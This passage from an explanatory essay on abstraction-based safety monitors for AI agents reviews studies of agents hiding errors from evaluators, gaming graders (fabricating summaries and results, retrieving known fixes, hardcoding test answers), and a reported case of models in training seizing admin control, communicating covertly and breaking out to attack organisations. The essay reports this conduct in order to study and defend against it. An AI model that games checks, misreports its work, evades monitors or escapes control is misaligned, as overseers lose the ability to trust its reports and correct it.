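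In the paper's main example, an agent installs two software packages and an evaluator reads the log. If the second installation fails, the agent can leave the error in the log or hide it. When the log contains nothing about the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried and failed. An evaluator who thinks skipping is more likely will rate that log above one with a visible error, so training favours hiding errors. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure strongly enough, training no longer favours this. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

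Evaluators should not always be suspicious, because the suspicion that prevents hidden errors can also cause overjustification. In another example, the default log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. If the evaluator distrusts this silence, the agent learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

The discrepancy would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because they could then predict the average result without looking at any log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests why feedback can become outdated during training. An evaluator who learned from early versions of the agent that silence usually means a skipped step will be wrong once hidden errors are common.

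Lang and colleagues' remedy is to model what the evaluator sees and believes. The learning method then looks for a return function that would lead a person with those beliefs to make the observed choices. In four test cases with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine the answer.

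The remaining failure has the same cause as a matching pair of traces, because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback can therefore determine only an average of the values of these two outcomes. A return function that gives an enormous reward to success with suppressed errors fits every choice the evaluator could make, so more comparisons can't rule it out. Some return functions that fit all the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

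The correction also requires the builder to know what each evaluator believes. Small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors if the feedback leaves no ambiguity. But people who watch a complicated system don't form beliefs about its entire state, so the model may not fit them at all. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of mixing cheap ratings from partial observations with some expensive ones from evaluators who see everything.

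### When a classifier guesses the missing facts

A program that evaluates predicates can make the same kind of guess. A reward machine is an automaton like the ones in the previous section, except that it gives a reward on some of its transitions. It gets its predicates from a labelling function, which is another name for an abstraction map. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that have no reliable labelling function and must estimate the machine's state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended that work. In both papers, the agents received correct rewards during training but used the estimate to choose their actions.

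In one task, an agent must drive through a junction, collect a package and drive home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. A simple labelling rule rounds each probability to true or false. If the light is green more often than red, the rule always labels a reversing car as not having run a red light. This makes crossing without looking seem better than waiting. In the 2024 experiments, agents that used this rule often reversed through red lights.

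Keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them causes a different error. In another task, a household robot has to make sure that several chores in the kitchen are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1 in 3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. If it treats each moment outside as a separate chance that the dishes are clean, its belief that they have been clean at some point after t steps is

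1 − (2/3)^t

The estimated probability is 56 percent after two steps, 87 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. The true probability is 33 percent throughout, because dirty dishes stay dirty until somebody washes them. Li and colleagues found that agents using this method often stayed in the hall and never entered the kitchen, even though the estimated probability that all the chores were done was high.

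As in the previous section, the formula holds only for independent events. Better labels wouldn't help, because the labelling function in this example already gives the correct probability, 1 in 3, at every step. The mistake is in how the answers are combined. This matters for builders who plan to use a language model to evaluate predicates. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled scenes nearly as well as a classifier trained for the purpose. But even an accurate model gets no more evidence from looking ten times at a burner hidden by a pan than from looking once.

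In the third task, mining, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from a worthless mineral. If it believes a square has a 30 percent chance of containing gold, digging there twice raises its belief to 51 percent, and digging k times raises it to 1 − 0.7^k. But a square that yielded nothing the first time will yield nothing again. In the 2022 experiments, where each move deducted 0.05 points, agents that updated their beliefs this way usually dug repeatedly in one square.

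Li and colleagues then gave some agents a rule that counted only the first dig in each square, and these agents were much more robust to errors in the labels. Such a rule works on a small grid, where a program can list the squares, but not for camera images, where no two views are alike. For images, they trained a neural network to estimate the state of the reward machine directly from the whole history, so that it could learn which observations depend on each other. In the traffic-light and kitchen tasks, agents with this network did about as well as agents given the true state. However, the network needs correct machine states as training examples, and it may be inaccurate for events that are rare in those examples, as dangerous events often are.

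*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a reward machine from noisy labels, so it doesn't need perfect ones. The method samples several possible versions of each recorded run, gives more weight to versions that come up often, and looks for a simple machine that fits the versions carrying most of the weight. In most of the main tests, the learned machines worked about as well as handwritten ones. With sensors that were right 80 percent of the time, performance began to fall on tasks that required visiting four places in order, and it dropped sharply at five.

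The method also computes the agent's reward from its beliefs. At each step, the reward is the increase in the probability that the task is complete, minus the increase in the probability that it has permanently failed. In principle, a belief that rises without new information can therefore earn reward. In the paper's example, a robot has a sensor for coffee machines that is right 99 percent of the time, but only 2 of the 108 squares contain one, so a detection means a 65 percent chance that the machine is there. If the robot stays put and the sensor gives the same reading twice more, its belief rises to 88 and then 96 percent, although it has learned nothing new.

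Parac and colleagues report that this had minimal practical impact in their experiments. One possible reason is that they assume it is known for certain when each run ends and whether it succeeded, and their method learns a new machine if its final beliefs disagree too much with those facts. In one test where all the relevant sensors were noisy, however, the handwritten machine, though correct, performed worse than the learned one because small false beliefs that the task was complete added up and could end the run early. A builder who computes rewards from beliefs should measure success with true labels, since a score based on the same beliefs would include the false gains.

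Learning the machine can also create a new omission. If the robot can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, every recorded run that reaches the office also includes the coffee step. Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then learn a machine without that step, even though the task requires it. A safety predicate could be left out in the same way if it were true in every successful run. The omission would matter once a new route let the robot reach its goal without satisfying the predicate.

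### Training on the abstraction or only watching with it

Optimisation pushes the agent directly towards a blind spot only if the abstraction affects the agent's reward. Suppose the kitchen agent earns points for errands, and the developer may or may not deduct 5 points for each alarm. The original monitor is in use, and its clock resets whenever the agent returns. The numbers are again invented.

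| Behaviour over an hour | Points for errands | Alarms | Score without deduction | Score with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One four-minute trip | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nine-minute trips, ten seconds apart | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| One long absence | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Without the deduction for alarms, the agent learns to stay out for the whole hour, which sets off the alarm. With the deduction, it learns to make nine-minute trips instead, and the pot boils dry without an alarm. Training on the alarms therefore replaced harm that the monitor could detect with harm that it couldn't.

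If a monitor's alarms don't affect the reward, training doesn't favour hidden harm over visible harm. The agent may still cause plenty of harm, and some of it may fall in a blind spot by chance, but the alarm rate remains useful evidence about the agent. Once the alarms have been part of the reward, a low alarm rate may mean that the agent is safe or that it has learned to avoid alarms, and the monitor can't distinguish between the two.

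The experiments by Li and colleagues fall between these cases, because the faulty estimate influenced the agents' choices but not their rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the quality of the estimate doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so an ideal learner with access to the full history would eventually stop reversing through red lights, although the trained agents fell short of that ideal. With a reward computed from the faulty labels, even an ideal learner would have kept reversing if that earned the most points.

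Keeping a monitor out of training takes some discipline. A developer may remove flagged runs from the training data, rewrite the agent's instructions until the alarms stop, or release whichever version raised the fewest alarms. Each of these uses the monitor to select behaviour, although choosing among a few versions selects much less strongly than thousands of training updates. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of the kitchen agent. Fifteen are harmless, four sometimes stay out too long in one trip, and one makes repeated nine-minute trips. Rejecting every version that raised an alarm leaves 16 and reduces the harmful share from 25 to about 6 percent, but the monitor can't identify the harmful version that remains.

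During training, stopping a run when the alarm sounds has a similar effect, because the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. A shield that is active in training also influences what the agent learns. This pressure can't make the agent break the rule the shield enforces, but it can increase harms the rule doesn't cover.

Some builders will still think it worthwhile to train on the alarms, particularly if the predicates cover the main hazards well. They can keep a separate set of predicates, such as total time away from the stove or the temperature of the pan, that they don't use to set rewards, select data or choose between versions. If alarms become less frequent during training while the pan gets hotter, the agent has probably found a gap.

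## How language-model agents have gamed coarse checks

Researchers were collecting examples of gamed checks well before language models could act as agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes two from a list that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published at DeepMind in 2020. In one, a boat in a racing game scored points for collecting power-ups, and it learned to circle and collect them instead of completing the race. In the other, a simulated claw had to grasp a ball while a person watched, and it learned to hover in front of the ball, which the person mistook for a grasp.

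The terms from the kitchen example apply to both cases. The boat's score recorded "collected a power-up" when the designers wanted "finished the race". The claw's evaluator could see where the claw appeared to be but not whether it held anything, so grasping and hovering fell into the same abstract state.

Neither system had any notion of what people wanted, but language models often do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes asking OpenAI's reasoning model o3 whether one of its plans for gaming a task followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably thought its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

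This difference may not matter for measurement. NIST, the US standards institute, argued in November 2025 that evaluators should define cheating by what they intended, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement either way. Similarly, harm in a monitor's blind spot matters whether or not the model understood that it was exploiting a gap.

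### What the checks left out

Some checks look at the form of the work and leave out its content. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. Four of them show the pattern:

| Setting | What the check recorded | What people wanted | What counted as gaming |
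|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | An answer to every task, in the right format | Real answers, and a report of any task the model couldn't do | Inventing an answer to a task whose file was empty |
| Customer service | Ratings from customers who received a link | A rating link for every customer | Withholding the link more often from angry customers |
| Sales | The total of the logged sales | Valid sales only | Logging an invalid sale to reach the quota |
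| Coding | Whether the code passed every test, one of which was wrong | Code that did what the description said | Passing the wrong test as well |

The data-entry setting most closely resembles a safety monitor with too few predicates. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, saw that it tested only the format, and made up a summary. The checker's predicates have the same truth values for a real summary and an invented one, so a run with a real summary and a run with an invented one form a matching pair.

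*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a similar case in a task that asked the agent to train and test a statistical model. The first check confirmed that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. One agent passed it by inventing plausible numbers and submitting an empty file. Only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the deception.

Other checks test only the result, not how the agent reached it. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of real software bugs that people have already fixed, and an agent succeeds if its repair passes the project's tests. Its users want to know whether the agent can work out a repair. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An auditor model read 731 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Max without seeing which had passed. It judged that in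 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it.

Cursor then blocked access to the projects' histories and most of the internet, and the score fell about 14 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points. If the block worked, the agent could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks behind those 55 points without looking up the fix. A builder therefore can't assume that an agent won't exploit a gap just because it can do the task properly.

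Checks can also test each part of a job without testing whether the parts work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features as a real user would. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because its features didn't share the information they needed to work together.

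In the same study, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable form) wrote a genuine one that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Later in the run, it produced a version that only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run compared only visible scores, so it kept the second version. A developer who releases whichever version raises the fewest alarms similarly risks choosing one that games the monitor.

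### Why the rates differ so much

Published rates of gaming range from zero to 100 percent, sometimes for the same model. METR found that o3 gamed 0.7 percent of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, but every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Overall, gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

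Later figures vary as widely. Thaman tested 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on multi-step tasks with naturally occurring shortcuts, and found gaming rates between 0 and 13.9 percent. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents gamed 57.1 percent of their runs. Rogero reports from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of a task set called MirrorCode in about 80 percent of its attempts. Each rate applies to a particular combination of model, task and check, so a builder can't carry it over to a different monitor.

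The rates may also be too low, because detection methods can miss gamed runs. METR checked the records of an older Claude model in two ways, by searching for suspiciously high scores and by using a monitoring model. Both methods found the same two gamed runs, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the score search alone found another.

Models game checks more often when the tasks are harder. Thaman made a harder version of each task that needed more honest work but left the shortcuts unchanged. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the gaming rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Those two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but a rise across all 13 models is unlikely to be chance. The absence of gaming on easy tasks is therefore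 weak evidence that a model won't game harder ones.

In longer chains of tasks, gaming increased sharply at the fifth step. This was the first step whose check used information hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer confirm that its work was good enough. Thaman thinks this uncertainty made shortcuts more attractive.

Telling an agent not to cheat has had mixed results. METR tried several additions to the prompt for one task, with 20 runs each. o3 planned to game the task in 80 percent of runs both with the original prompt and when asked not to cheat, and in 95 percent when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. A one-week replication on BlueDot's blog found gaming in all 10 runs of a similar test. Clearer instructions didn't help, but a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced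 gaming to 3 runs in 10. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts about valid methods lowered the rate of gaming by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports much larger effects. It alters the tests of coding tasks so that they contradict the written description, which means an agent can pass only by violating the description. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions cut the share that OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed from 92 to 1 percent, although o3 still gamed 33 percent. On larger software projects, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent.

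Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail often worked better. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, the gaming rate on the larger projects fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting models skip an unsolvable data-entry task reduced gaming to below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. Similarly, a kitchen agent that can report that it can't both fetch the package and watch the stove has less reason to try to get around the clock.

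### Gaming after training

The previous section's theory predicts that training on an incomplete score encourages gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four openly available models before and after they were trained to reason at length, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32 to 170 percent. Averaged over the models, it rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to game it.

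Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models has a similar weakness. DeepSeek-V3 gamed 0.6 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero gamed 13.9 percent. Both started from the same base model, but their later training differed in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, because they trained models themselves. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text. Some puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score, which measures what the designer wanted.

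One puzzle is based on the boat game. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. Before training, hidden scores were mostly higher than observed ones, so the usual gap was absent. Çağatan and Zhao then trained versions of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model, on the observed reward. The two larger versions learned to step on and off a single tile, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much bigger model without this training, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Anyone who looked only at the observed reward would have rated the two behaviours almost equal.

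Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration. The models found the loop almost immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no better behaviour to reinforce. In another puzzle, an agent can take a forbidden short cut while its supervisor is away. Encouraging exploration in that puzzle's prompt only delayed the same outcome.

A good hidden score can be misleading too. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on safety because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect.

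Attempts to produce gaming through training sometimes fail. *hacktrace* (2026) studies a penalty on gaming and lists ten coding runs without it. Seven ended with a model that passed the visible tests on at least 90 percent of problems but passed all the tests on only about 2 percent. By contrast, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models of 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to game coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The difference may arise because training can reinforce only what a model already tries. In a sample that *hacktrace* collected from a 14-billion-parameter model, 22.9 percent of attempts at the training problems already included a shortcut. A builder who is about to train an agent against a check should therefore first measure how often the agent already tries to game it.

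### Do more capable models game more?

Jain's results suggest that newer Claude models game benchmarks more. Blocking access to the answers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by less than 1 point, but lowered the newer Opus 4.8 Max's score by 14.1 points. OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same rise. Zhong and colleagues found that models with better scores on the original benchmarks generally gamed the impossible versions more, except in Anthropic's Claude family, whose newer models gamed them less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did.

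Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, with larger gaps in weaker models. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts. Jain measures how much hidden answers help an agent, and finding them takes skill. Zhao and colleagues count every difference between visible and held-out results, and few of those differences were deliberate exploits. Most came from features that didn't work together or from unusual cases that the program handled badly. *SpecBench* therefore counts it as gaming when a weak model tries honestly and builds a poor database. The broader count is more useful to someone relying on the check, because the defective database passes regardless of what the agent intended, but the narrower count is better for finding out whether the agent will seek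 out gaps.

Capability doesn't determine the rate of gaming, even under the narrower count. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of tasks and gamed none, while o3 completed 87.9 percent and gamed 11.8 percent. Training seems more likely to explain the difference. Results on whether gaming becomes more frequent are mixed, but the evidence that it becomes more sophisticated is stronger. Rogero traces a progression from simple loopholes to deliberate, multi-step plans.

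### When a builder closes one route

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a coding agent trained on real bugs whose fixes were already public. The team took the standard precaution of removing the parts of each project's history that could reveal the fix. Later in training, as the agent became more capable, it found other ways to retrieve the fixes over the network. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work such as installing software and reading documentation, so the team instead blocked network commands that pointed to code repositories and told the agent why. The team checked manually and found that this effectively ended the gaming.

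The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes the same leak and the same kind of repair, but this team checked repeatedly after the repair and found no gaming. The team had measured the original problem by counting certain keywords in the agent's commands. If it checked the repair in the same way, it could have missed new gaming that used different commands.

Blocking one way of gaming a check leaves the others open. Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, a model that had mostly gamed the tasks by editing tests. Other models could still tailor their code to the tests. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks.

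When Thaman combined several measures, including stricter checks and less access to files, the rate of gaming across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, a reduction of 87.7 percent. The most effective single measure would have reduced it by only 41.5 percent. The share of completed tasks barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

However, these agents received no further training against the new restrictions. Thaman's figure measures how much of the current gaming a repair prevents, while the Qwen Team's experience shows that training can bring out ways of gaming the check that were rare or absent when the builder made the repair. A builder who is still training the agent has to keep checking for new gaming after each fix.

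Adding more checks does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap for the database task shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points because the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

The most serious case so far caused real damage. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to exchange messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026 after a crash, revoked the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently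 to cheat on their assigned tests.

### From graders to safety monitors

Most of the agents in these studies behaved as if they were seeking a high score, and most of the checks graded finished work. A safety monitor watches for harm during a run, and an agent gains nothing by gaming it unless the alarms affect its reward or interfere with its task. METR called the gaming it had seen relatively benign, partly because o3 described its methods openly. Some of the tests also made gaming unusually likely by planting shortcuts or making honest success impossible, and agents may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A builder can't use the rates from these studies to predict how often a household agent will evade a rule about the stove.

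The failures of the checks themselves transfer more directly to safety monitors. A monitor that records only whether the agent filed a safety report will accept an invented report, just as the data-entry check accepted an invented summary, because real and invented reports leave the same trace whatever the agent's motive. In the studies, some agents also read a check, worked out what it measured and acted on that knowledge, so a builder should keep the code and data behind the monitor's predicates out of the agent's reach.

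Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened monitoring and review. Transluce found high rates of both, and nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Rogero also reports Anthropic's finding that models which learned to game their training tasks became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. An agent that has gamed only graders so far is therefore not a safe choice for work checked by a safety monitor.

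Gaming also distorts the choice between agents. NIST warns that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions, because models that exploit the loopholes score higher. Zhao and colleagues could tell good programs from bad ones only because they had held back some tests that the agents never saw and the search program never used. The separate predicates that a builder keeps out of training serve the same purpose.

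## Refining the abstraction where it hides harm

When a check leaves out a fact it needs, the builder has to add it by splitting an abstract state, so that the monitor can distinguish cases it used to merge. Engineers who verify hardware and software have automated this kind of repair since the 1990s, but mostly for the opposite problem, where the abstraction includes dangers that the real system doesn't contain.

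### How refinement removes a false alarm

The standard method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, describe it for model checking, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach. Most real designs have too many states for that. CEGAR therefore examines an over-approximation and adds detail only where the lack of it causes a false alarm:

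1. Build a coarse abstract model. One abstract state leads to another if at least one concrete state in the first can move to a concrete state in the second.
2. Check whether any path in this model reaches an unsafe state. If none does, the real system is safe too, and the procedure ends.
3. If there is such a path, test whether the real system can follow it. Begin with the concrete states in which the system can start, work out which concrete states they lead to in the path's second abstract state, then in its third, and so on. If any remain at the end, the path is a genuine fault.
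4. If none remain at some point, the path is spurious. Split the last abstract state that the real system could reach in a way that removes the path, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is valid because a rule that holds for all runs of an over-approximation also holds for all runs of the real system, as *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) explains. Step 3 is needed because a bad run in the abstraction does not by itself show that the real system has one.

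Clarke and colleagues illustrate steps 3 and 4 with a system of 12 numbered states in four groups of three. The abstract model contains a path through all four groups. The real system can reach every state in the first two groups but only state 9 in the third, and state 9 doesn't lead to the fourth group. The abstract model links the third group to the fourth because state 7, also in the third group, leads to the fourth, but the system never reaches state 7. The split has to put states 7 and 9 in separate groups, and state 8 can go with either.

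In the kitchen example, suppose the builder wants to prove that a particular agent always keeps the ten-minute rule. While the agent is out, it reads a clock once a minute, and its program always brings it back within a minute of reading 5. Readings of 6 to 9 never occur, so the program has no instruction for them, and in the model the agent can stay out after any of them.

With the three original predicates, the checker finds the path (0,1,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,0,1), in which the agent turns on the stove, leaves, and exceeds the limit. But when the real agent enters (1,0,0), it has just left and the clock reads 0. A minute later the clock reads 1, well within the limit, so the path is spurious. The abstract link to (1,0,1) comes from a reading of 9, which shares the state (1,0,0) with the reading of 0. The builder has to split that state somewhere between the two readings.

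Any cut between 0 and 9 removes this path, but where the cut falls determines how many rounds follow. Clarke and colleagues' tool groups the irrelevant states with the dangerous ones, so it would separate 0 from 1–9. The checker would then find a path through a reading of 1, and the next split would separate 1 from 2–9. The proof would succeed only after six rounds. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) instead works backwards from the bad state to find the weakest condition that avoids it. In the kitchen, this takes four rounds, with cuts at 9, 8, 7 and 6. A builder who chose the predicate "at least 6 minutes out" would need only one round, because no reading of 5 or less leads to a reading of 6.

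Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They used a faster rule on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with roughly 500 registers, which two other leading model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

### Computing the new predicate from the false path

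Many tools derive the predicate by Craig interpolation, which Rümmer (2026) surveys in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*. The tool splits the false path in two and looks for a statement that follows from the first part, rules out the error in the second, and mentions only quantities that both parts share. Such a statement, called an interpolant, is only a candidate for the predicate, because more than one can meet these conditions. On the kitchen path, both "the clock reads less than 6" and "the clock reads 0" meet them, but the second leads to more rounds of refinement.

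Rümmer's example is a short program that computes Fibonacci numbers. The goal is to prove that the result, a, is never negative. A tool could establish that a is 1 after one turn of the loop, 1 after two and 2 after three, and go on forever. The statement that a and the program's other running value, b, are both at least 0 covers every number of turns at once.

*Automated Abstraction Refinement for Information Flow Security in Embedded Systems* (Becker-Kupczok, Ernst and Herber, 2026) presents a tool that uses refinement to check whether confidential inputs to a chip design can influence its public outputs. In one example, a process alternately writes public and confidential data to a shared variable, and a flag records which kind it holds. A second process publishes the variable only when the flag marks it as public. If the abstraction doesn't track the flag, the analysis reports a leak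 that cannot happen.

The tool starts by tracking no values except constants, and it uses three rules of thumb to decide what to add:

- **Partial descendants:** when the analysis can't tell which branch the program will take, count the states that some branches lead to and others don't. If there are many, track the values that decide the branch.
- **Splitters:** track a condition if leaving it unknown changes which processes are waiting for which events.
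- **Path resolution:** when the analysis reports a leak, look for the conditions that control the steps along the leaking path, and track the values behind them.

A refinement is rejected if the analysis using it takes longer than ten seconds plus five times the longest successful run so far.

Becker-Kupczok and colleagues tested the tool on four designs in which several components share a connection. Three produced false alarms. Path resolution removed all of them but increased the number of states, from 43 to 48 in one design and from 24 to 79 or 147 in another. In the fourth design, the first two rules cut the number of states from 3,528,620 to 170. Extra detail can shrink a model because the analysis no longer explores branches that the program would never take.

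These results concern only false alarms, and the four designs are small. One variant of the tool also declares a design secure if no single leaking path appears in every abstraction it has tried. Becker-Kupczok and colleagues believe their method of matching paths between abstractions is sound but give no formal proof. A mistake in the matching would make the tool miss a real leak.

### Why a blind spot produces no counterexample

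CEGAR refines the abstraction only when the checker finds a path to a state labelled unsafe. When a towel catches fire on the burner, the trace stays in (1,1,0), which the builder labelled safe, so the checker finds no such path. The procedure ends at step 2 with a correct proof that the agent keeps the ten-minute rule, even though the kitchen is on fire.

Under Clarke and colleagues' theorem, a successful check carries over to the real system only if concrete states that share an abstract state agree on every basic statement in the specification. The three kitchen predicates don't meet this condition for "a towel touches a lit burner", because they group states where it is true with states where it is false. Clarke and colleagues' tool avoids the problem for any rule it is given, because it builds the first abstraction from the statements in the specification and the conditions in the program.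 A rule about towels would therefore add the towel predicate, but no step in the procedure would lead anyone to write that rule.

The same is true of ProbGuard, which also takes its predicates from the safety rule. Wang and colleagues list better predicate discovery and abstraction refinement as future work.

| | False alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The error | The abstraction allows a path to harm that the real system can't follow | A state labelled safe contains harmful concrete states |
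| Where the evidence comes from | The abstract model | A real or simulated run that ends in harm |
| Effect of the split | Removes a path to an unsafe state | Creates a new unsafe state |

To repair a blind spot, the designer needs a witness, which is a concrete trajectory that ends in harm even though the monitor accepts its abstract trace.

### Where witnesses come from

Simulation is the easiest way to find unsafe behaviour. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of search. A falsifier reports only genuine failures, while a verifier also finds a failure whenever one exists. For an agent in a real household, a builder can usually get only a falsifier, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the agent is safe. The simulator also has to represent the harm. The one Chang and colleagues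 used doesn't model temperature, so it can't produce a burn.

Incident reviews can reveal hazards that nobody thought to simulate. They require a record of the concrete states, and someone must have noticed the harm or a near miss, such as a scorched towel. A log of abstract states is useless here because it shows (1,1,0) throughout. A builder who wants to learn from incidents has to keep some raw data, such as camera images, for at least a short time, despite the loss of privacy.

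Audits of random samples can find harm that nobody has noticed. The auditor should draw the samples from runs in which the monitor raised no alarm, because those runs contain the harm it missed. If harm occurs in one in a thousand of these runs, the builder needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the auditor recognises it. Audits therefore work well for finding common gaps but often miss rare ones. Red-team exercises, in which people deliberately look for ways to cause harm, can find rare gaps much faster, but the number they find doesn't indicate how often the harm happens in normal use.

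Users also produce witnesses as they work. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) refines the rules of AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor, using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It points out that users already label individual actions when they approve or reject an agent's borderline requests. These labels are a convenient source of false alarms but probably a weaker source of blind spots, because an agent asks about actions that already look doubtful, not harmful ones that look safe, such as putting down the towel.

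### A second round, starting from the towel

Suppose a camera records the agent laying a towel across a lit burner at 6.10 pm, and the towel starts to smoke at 6.12. The builder first replays the recording through the abstraction map. The trace is (0,1,0) followed by a long run of (1,1,0), and the monitor accepts it. If the trace had contained an unsafe state, the fault would have been in the monitor's response, and adding a predicate would not have fixed it.

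Next, the builder chooses which moment to detect. Detecting smoke would be too late, and detecting the towel in the kitchen would be too early, so the best candidate is the moment the towel touches the burner. That concrete state lies in the abstract state (1,1,0), so the builder should split (1,1,0).

The builder then collects harmless concrete states from the same abstract state, such as cooking with the towel on its hook, and looks for a predicate that separates them from the witness. "A towel touches a lit burner" is one such predicate. Adding it to the map as a fourth predicate splits (1,1,0) into (1,1,0,0), which stays safe, and (1,1,0,1), which the builder labels unsafe.

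Standard refinement can now take over, because the abstract model contains an unsafe state for the checker to find. The checker will report a path from (1,1,0,0) to (1,1,0,1), which the recording proves is real. It may also report spurious paths, such as one in which the towel falls from a hook on the far side of the room. CEGAR can remove these, which makes the repaired monitor usable.

### Picking a predicate that covers more than one accident

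The towel predicate fits one accident very closely. Suppose the builder has four witnesses: two with a towel on the burner, one with a paper bag on it, and one with an oven glove just beside it. The builder also has 200 harmless states from (1,1,0). The counts in the table are invented.

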